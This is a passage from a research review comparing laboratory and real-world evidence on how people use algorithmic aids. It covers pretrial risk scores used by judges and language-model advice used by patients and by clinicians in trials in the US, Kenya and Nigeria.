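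Judges also have a lot of information about each defendant and seldom find out how their predictions turned out. The new conditions are closer to a courtroom than the original ones, although online workers still made the predictions. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

### Online participants with a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested decision support more directly, using a risk score they built from records of felony defendants in large American counties. The score was about as accurate as COMPAS and the PSA. Each of 554 Mechanical Turk workers read 25 short defendant profiles, which included race and sex, and estimated the chance, in steps of 10%, that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw the score. This was a proxy task because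 participants predicted what defendants would do and did not decide whom to release.

Participants got $2 plus a bonus for each prediction:

bonus = $0.08 × (1 − (prediction − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A participant who estimated a 30% risk for a defendant who complied with the terms earned 7.3 cents, and the worst possible mistake cost 8 cents. The table shows the average value of the part in brackets, which Green and Chen call the reward. A false positive is an estimate above the 50% threshold for a defendant who complied with the terms.

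| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but participants would have done better still by copying it. They might also have done as well by ignoring the profiles and answering "30%" every time. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset broke the terms of their release. If the same was true of the 500 people in the experiment, that answer would have earned an average reward of 0.791, slightly more than participants who saw the score earned.

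Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far it moved the average estimate for each defendant towards its prediction. On average, it closed 61% of the gap. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was the same regardless of the defendant's race. When it was higher, it closed 68% of the gap for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

In absolute terms, the difference was small. The higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not explain this once Green and Chen controlled for other facts about the defendants. Black defendants in the dataset had more earlier arrests and convictions, and participants seem to have counted these again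 even though the score already included them.

Participants evaluated their own performance poorly, and the more confident ones performed worse. They also could not tell whether the score had been accurate for the defendants they saw. This experiment gives some reason to doubt a common defense of risk scores, that judges can decide when to trust a score.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in all pretrial decisions. Green and Chen describe a study of the effects by the economist Megan Stevenson. The score recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. So even at the peak, judges did not follow a recommendation for release without payment for at least 55% of all defendants. The study found no effect on racial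 disparities.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for judges to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. The evidence from Virginia is only indirectly about pretrial release, but it is unusually detailed. The score was supposed to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison by recommending alternative sentences for them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for this recommendation. The two groups were otherwise very similar. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

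The score clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, while total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the change had helped courts lock up the more dangerous people. In the version published in 2024, they again report no detectable gain in public safety.

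Researchers had expected much more from risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which an algorithm, rather than a judge, decided whom to detain before trial, and crime fell by up to 24% without an increase in the jail population. In Virginia, judges often spared young people with high scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so judges who are lenient toward young defendants give up much of the benefit the simulation predicted.

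The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a score may lead officials to give more weight to risk and less to other aims. The four-point increase fits that warning, although the judges evidently kept it well below 15 points by departing from some recommendations.

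Some places report better results. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and related reforms, and MDRC found no increase in missed court dates or new charges. Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) also reports favourably on reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio. But the reforms in those two places gave judges a risk score and also sent people to treatment instead of jail, and Mecklenburg changed several policies together. The results are encouraging for using jail less, but they do not show what the scores contributed.

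### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a risk score from the effects of other reforms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such trial of a risk score in real court decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record for even-numbered cases, and decided odd-numbered cases without the printout.

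The officials mainly chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail, and they were free to ignore the score. They were court commissioners, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, though the research papers call them judges.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Judges gave a signature bond at almost the same rate without the score (74.8% of cases) as with it (74.4%). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data and also counted how often judges agreed with the recommendation.

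| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

As in Virginia, the score changed who got the harsher decision but not how many people did. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had. The score closed about 19% of the gap between the judges and the recommendation (probably between 6% and 32%, allowing for chance). Green and Chen's participants closed 61% of theirs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges made yes/no decisions and the participants estimated probabilities, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the score had much less influence in court.

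This influence may be larger than the trial measured, because the same people decided cases with and without the score. If they learned from the printouts which facts the formula counted, they could have applied the same reasoning in cases without one.

### Judging a decision when the outcome is missing

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 commit a new crime. Those 14 releases were mistakes, at least in hindsight. The judge made 14 mistakes in total if all 30 detained defendants would have committed crimes, and 44 if none would have. This is called the selective-labels problem because the judge's own decisions select which cases get a "label", or known outcome.

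Laboratory studies avoid the problem by leaving out defendants who were detained. Green and Chen used only defendants who had been released, so that every prediction could be checked against what happened. But judges had already detained many of the people who seemed most dangerous. Those released despite a bad record may have had something in their favour that the dataset does not include, such as a steady job. A model trained on them could then underestimate the risk of people whom judges detained but who look the same in the data.

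Ben-Michael and colleagues used random assignment to partly solve this problem for Dane County. A judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind of mistake. Because the cases were assigned at random, about the same share of people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. So if a larger share of one group got a signature bond and behaved well, a correspondingly smaller share of that group must have had to post cash needlessly.

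The figures below, calculated from the counts by Imai and colleagues, show how this works for new crimes.

| Per 100 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

With the score, there were about 1.1 fewer harmful releases and 0.7 fewer needless demands for cash per 100 cases. That is nearly two fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but the margin of error is about seven in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

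They also estimated how the score would have done alone. Because judges had decided every case, they calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. For violent crime, it would have led to significantly more mistakes overall.

The judges may have done better because they were more lenient, rather than because they were better at recognising dangerous people. The local rules recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. Only about 5% of the defendants committed a violent crime, so the more lenient decision-maker will nearly always do better if a needless demand for cash counts as much as a harmful release. The same scores might have done better with a different cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this partly by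 varying how much each mistake counted. For violent crime, the judges still did better if a needless demand for cash counted at least 0.35 times as much as a harmful release.

These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The final report covers the whole trial and should take precedence. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. In January 2020, while researchers were still collecting outcomes, the county began providing the score for all eligible defendants in custody, a change Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

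### What a judge knows and answers for

A judge in Dane County had much more information than a short profile provides. Every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or earlier crimes. Under state law, the judge was also supposed to consider ties to the community. An online participant who departs from a score has almost no information that the score lacks, whereas a judge who does so may be ignoring good advice but may also know something relevant or have a legal reason to be lenient.

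A judge's mistakes can also become public. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low risk score may protect them from blame. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, but average sentences for sex offenders fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient when someone had a low official risk score, though they could not test this.

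Judges can also use scores to justify punitive decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes them citing scores selectively for this purpose in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Online participants have no reason to use a score in either way, because nobody asks them to defend their answers.

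Judges also differ in how they use risk scores. *Judging Risk* reports that use varied widely among Virginia judges, and that a survey found their attitudes sharply divided. A statewide average can therefore obscure large differences between courts in how much the score matters.

### Which laboratory findings reappeared in court

| Finding with online participants | Evidence from courts |
|---|---|
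| People often depart from the score | Also true in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County |
| Seeing the score makes people somewhat more accurate | No detectable improvement in decisions in Dane County, and no clear fall in reoffending in Virginia |
| The score alone does better than people | The reverse in Dane County, probably in part because of the cutoff |
| Higher scores have more influence when the defendant is Black | No overall effect on racial disparities in any of the three places, but a wider gap in the Virginia courts that used the score most |

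As in the experiments, judges in real courts did not simply obey the score, and their decisions changed far less than the 61% influence would suggest. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on judges and AI and concludes that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have been modest at most.

The gain in accuracy may not have reappeared with judges because the online participants' accuracy was so low to begin with. Without the score, their average reward was 0.756, barely above the 0.75 they would have earned by answering "50%" every time, so almost any sensible advice would have helped them. A judge who already knows the defendant's record and has handled hundreds of similar cases has less to learn from a formula based mostly on that record.

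The racial findings are the hardest to compare. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants widened. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with the same score. The second reason resembles what Green and Chen saw online, although the judges were choosing sentences rather than estimating risk.

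The Dane County trial provides little evidence on whether seeing the score affects judges' decisions differently by race. When judges saw the score, the share of defendants who got a signature bond rose by about one percentage point among non-white defendants and fell by about 1.6 points among white defendants. The margin of error on the difference between these changes is about eight points, while the racial difference in Green and Chen's experiment was little more than one point on the scale of estimated risk. A trial would need many times more cases to detect an effect that small.

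## Language models for medical advice in tests and in clinics

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, replies in words to whatever the user types, whereas a risk score gives the same number to every judge who opens the same file. Users of a language model may therefore introduce errors by leaving out something important. Researchers have tested these models on exam questions, with members of the public and doctors who consult them about written cases, and with clinicians who use them while treating patients.

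### Exam questions

Medical exam questions are an easy way to test a language model because they have agreed answers that a computer can mark. *From Tool to Teammate* cites evaluations in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, performed nearly as well as experts on exams such as the US medical licensing exam. But an exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in one paragraph, so the model doesn't have to speak to the patient and decide which facts matter, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

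Lai and colleagues complain about convenient datasets, and the computer scientist Deborah Raji makes a similar complaint about medical exams. Exams are "just the most available medical tests out there", she says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly*. She thinks high exam scores have created optimism that is now leading people to try the models on patients. She would rather build tests from the questions staff ask a model during a pilot. These tests would cover tasks that exams leave out, such as summarising a doctor's notes.

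Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in healthcare and found that only 5% used data from real patient care, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy, but fewer than 5% assessed whether a model was ready to deploy. Inside Precision Medicine reports that critics have compared this to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire.

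In a newer and larger count, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help them find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

The two reviews covered different studies and may have defined patient data differently, so the difference between 5% and 23% does not prove that research has improved. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies, found a similar share, 24%. Another 26% of its studies did not describe their data well enough for the reviewers to classify them.

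Fewer than 23% of the studies tested these models in use, because a study can run a model on old patient records without any doctor or patient seeing the answers. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies, or about one in 240, were randomised trials that used real patient data and followed events as they happened.

### Members of the public with written scenarios

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on how well the public can use language models for medical decisions. The researchers recruited 1,298 online participants to represent UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to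 an emergency department.

Some participants consulted a language model. The control group used their usual sources, such as an internet search, the National Health Service website or their own experience. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
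|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure.

The drop from 95% to under 35% is in how often the condition was named correctly. A person with a dangerous headache mainly needs to know that they should go to hospital, and the models alone chose the right action only slightly more than half the time. The gap between the models and the people using them was about 12 percentage points for choosing the right action, compared with 60 for naming the condition. The models usually identified the illness but failed to convey it to the user, and they were often wrong about how urgent it was even when no user was involved.

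### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read about 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information because they did not know what it needed. The models sometimes gave misleading answers, and often gave a mix of good and bad advice that participants found hard to separate. Some participants misunderstood or ignored good advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

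In one scenario the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. One participant told the model about a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model suggested lying down in a dark room. A doctor who heard "terrible" could have asked whether it was the worst headache of the patient's life. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

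This was also a laboratory study, because the participants were not ill. They were given a doctor's description of the symptoms, which probably made the task easier, since a real patient has to notice the stiff neck and realise that it matters. But a real patient can answer further questions about how the pain feels, and has much more reason to read the reply carefully. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well people do when they consult a chatbot while ill. This matters because about one in six American adults ask a chatbot about health at least once a month.

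### Simulated users

Because experiments with people are slow, many developers test chatbots on simulated users instead. A second program, often another language model, plays a patient from a written profile. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) explains that this method lets researchers run large, controlled tests without recruiting anyone.

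Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated conversations nor standard benchmarks predicted the difficulties that people had (Nature Asia, 2026). A likely reason is that a language model given a list of symptoms will usually pass most of them on clearly and will understand the reply, whereas the participants failed at both steps.

*PSI-Bench* (2026) also finds that simulated patients with depression behave differently from real ones, to a degree that depends partly on which model simulates the patient. Developers might be able to make simulated users more realistic by having them forget symptoms or misread advice, but someone first has to study real users to learn how often they do this. Simulated users are still a cheap way to find some faults, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a clear and cooperative patient is unlikely to do better with a confused one.

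### Doctors with written cases

Doctors presumably know what to tell a model and how to judge its answer. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They randomly assigned 50 American doctors, nearly half of them still in training, to work with or without it. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites.

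The doctors had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated improvement was two percentage points, with a margin of error ranging from four points worse to eight points better. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a doctor, its median score was 92%.

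GPT-4's 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly, so it does not prove that doctors get in the way, though many people would read it that way. The right final diagnosis earned only two points, and many of the others came from listing evidence and next steps. A model can write all of that in seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. The 92% also comes from only three runs through six cases, and GPT-4's true lead over doctors working without it could be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

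The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts. Of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group, nine had used it at most once. Doctors who used it more than once a month seemed to benefit more, but there were too few of them to be sure. Goh and colleagues warn against using such a model without a doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

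Later experiments had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat the patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those without it. The model may help more with treatment plans because they involve many things to remember and often have no single right answer, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the available studies and found that clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

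At least two randomised trials have tested language models in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez's review from October 2026 calls the trial by Goh and colleagues the only one. *From Tool to Teammate* describes another, in which researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis because doctors in the earlier trial might have lacked skill in writing instructions for the model. Training doctors may not solve every problem, since Sánchez also cites an experiment in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

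### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda added AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, to the software clinicians use to write their notes.

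In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the notes automatically each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red warning appears on top of the notes, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

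Penda found several problems that no exam question would have revealed. When the advice arrived after a clinician had explained the plan to the patient, changing the plan was awkward. The tool also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda's staff discovered only by watching clinicians work. At first it gave too many red warnings about details missing from the patient's history, so Penda made its criteria for them less strict.

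From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without it).

### Errors found in the notes

A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers visits from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates were calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided that Korom and colleagues report.

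| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These improvements are useful, but the panel still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with the tool. The improvements also depend on difficult judgements, as two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

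The panel saw only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult prompted its users to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. If a clinician asked about allergies but did not write down the answer, the panel might count a history-taking error that the clinician had not made. This may be why history-taking errors fell the most, but it is less likely to explain the reduction in wrong prescriptions.

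In the opening weeks, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

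Clinicians seemed to learn from the warnings too. The share of visits in which the tool's first response to any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see it. A one-hour experiment could not have detected this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of such a tool into two parts:

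total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes the first time someone uses it, and the habituation effect is the further change with repeated use. A tool can look useless on the first day and help later, or help at first and then lose its effect as people start to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools took these changes into account.

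### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 60% did not answer. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

How patients feel is an imperfect measure of their care. Patients whose clinician prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek further care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medicines (12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with the medicine they wanted.

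Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later, separate trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

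Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients than the control group. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The margin of error runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

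A small benefit would be hard to detect because about 98% of the patients recovered without a treatment failure. Preventing a quarter of all failures would help only five patients in 1,000. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

Rare successes can still matter greatly to the people involved. A clinician at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her spot a child's illness that she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," the clinician said. One such case would barely change the average for thousands of patients, most of them with infections.

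As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this result in its headline. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the correct antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

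### Notes and patients in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better notes mean better decisions, using 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the treatment. The doctor later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

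The study took place in a clinic with health workers and ill patients, but it resembled a laboratory study because nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that share by only about one percentage point, with a margin of error from a four-point decrease to a two-point increase. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines that patients needed, but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

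Abaluck and colleagues also sent the notes for 59 patients to academic doctors who had never met the patients. These reviewers thought the feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the clinic's doctors found a reduction of about four points, which was not statistically significant. With so few patients, part of this gap could be chance. The gap came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment.

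Laboratory tests were a more objective check. Following the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The Nigerian results are a reason to be cautious about the error rates in Nairobi, because those rates also came from doctors who had read only the notes. The improvements in Nairobi may still be real, since the tools, staff and patients were different, and Penda had adapted its tool to its own clinics and coached the people who used it.

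### What newer models could change

The models used in these studies are all now well behind the best available. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues say that their result reflects one point in time and that readers should expect newer versions to do better.

Better answers from the models would clearly help in some cases. On their own, the models in Bean's experiment chose the right action only 56% of the time. In Kano, the model's recommendations about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. If the model made fewer bad recommendations, health workers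 would have fewer to filter out.

The models alone already identified a relevant condition in 95% of Bean's scenarios, so even a perfect model could improve on that by only five percentage points. Accuracy fell when participants used the models because of what they typed and what they did with the reply. A newer model might reduce this loss by asking about missing symptoms or by stating the most urgent advice first. Only another experiment with people can show whether they would then give better information and follow the advice. Bean and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment in other countries and over time.

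Missing information is only part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues also gave their model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, which were presumably more complete than the health worker's. The model's feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

A more capable model may also be slower. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which it considered more important than the better reasoning of slower models because late advice is hard to act on.

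Clinicians also may not act on good advice. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. A better model could improve the 8% of warnings that the experts rated lower, but most of the unused advice was already good.

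## How participants, incentives and task design change the results

A clinic differs from an online experiment in many ways at once, so when their results differ, it is rarely clear which difference is responsible. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest the same can be more informative. In such experiments, researchers have varied how common cancer is in a set of mammograms and whether doctors know they are being timed. Others have varied the task, the pay, the participants' training, the information on the screen and the number of decisions.

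### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a proxy task gives the same results as the decision it stands in for. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals, and it was wrong about six. Each answer came with one of two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates and left the participant to work out what they had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

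In the proxy experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would answer. In a separate experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's answer and explanation. In both experiments, participants who saw explanations got one kind for half of the meals and a second kind for the other half.

Participants in the proxy task preferred and trusted the AI that showed similar plates. Participants who made the decisions preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. A designer who asked these decision-makers which version they liked would therefore have chosen the one with which they missed more errors. The ratings from the proxy task favoured the more useful version, but probably only by luck. The experiments are stronger evidence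 against choosing a design by its ratings than against proxy tasks in general.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention, because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer but can skip it when judging a meal. The experiments also differed in smaller ways. Only the proxy task revealed the fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently. In a third study, participants reasoned aloud while making the decisions, and this method of observing them seemed to make them think harder than they otherwise would have.

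### Effort and payment

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Online participants had to pick the true exit from four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

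In an experiment with 340 people, over-reliance was higher in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the AI's suggested path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where tracing a path is far easier than finding one. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following it takes nearly as long as solving the maze. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

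The researchers then varied the pay. Each of 114 people solved half of their mazes for one cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents. Each half had about eight mazes, so people could earn at most about 8 cents from one and $4 from the other. Over-reliance was lower at the higher rate, by an estimated 0.93 (margin of error 0.41 to 1.46). The researchers do not give this in percentage points, but the size of their other estimates suggests it is in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents. That would be the difference between, for example, accepting 50% of wrong answers and accepting about 28%.

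This comparison may exaggerate the effect of pay, because people who have just earned 50 cents for a maze may see little point in solving the next one for a cent. People who only ever get a cent might try harder. Still, the result suggests that experiments with trivial bonuses can overstate how often people follow bad advice.

Higher stakes help people catch the AI's mistakes mainly in tasks where they can find the error by putting in more effort. In discovery tasks such as predicting re-arrest, higher stakes may make people think longer without making them much better at spotting mistakes.

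Researchers seldom explain how they decide what to pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowdwork studies of AI-assisted decisions published up to November 2023. Researchers reported a base payment in 83 of them and a bonus in 52, mostly without saying how they had chosen the amounts. They used pay for a stated purpose in 36 studies, usually to make the experiment more realistic, and discussed how pay might have affected the results in only 12.

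The form of a bonus can matter as much as its size. In one reviewed study, participants got $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. Anyone who could exceed 65% by copying the AI had no financial reason to look for its errors. In another study, participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one, so every AI error they caught increased their pay.

The few studies that varied the amount of money at stake found different effects. Kaur and colleagues cite one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model. These results are compatible because people can check an answer more carefully when more money depends on it without changing their opinion of the system.

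### Doctors who received wrong advice

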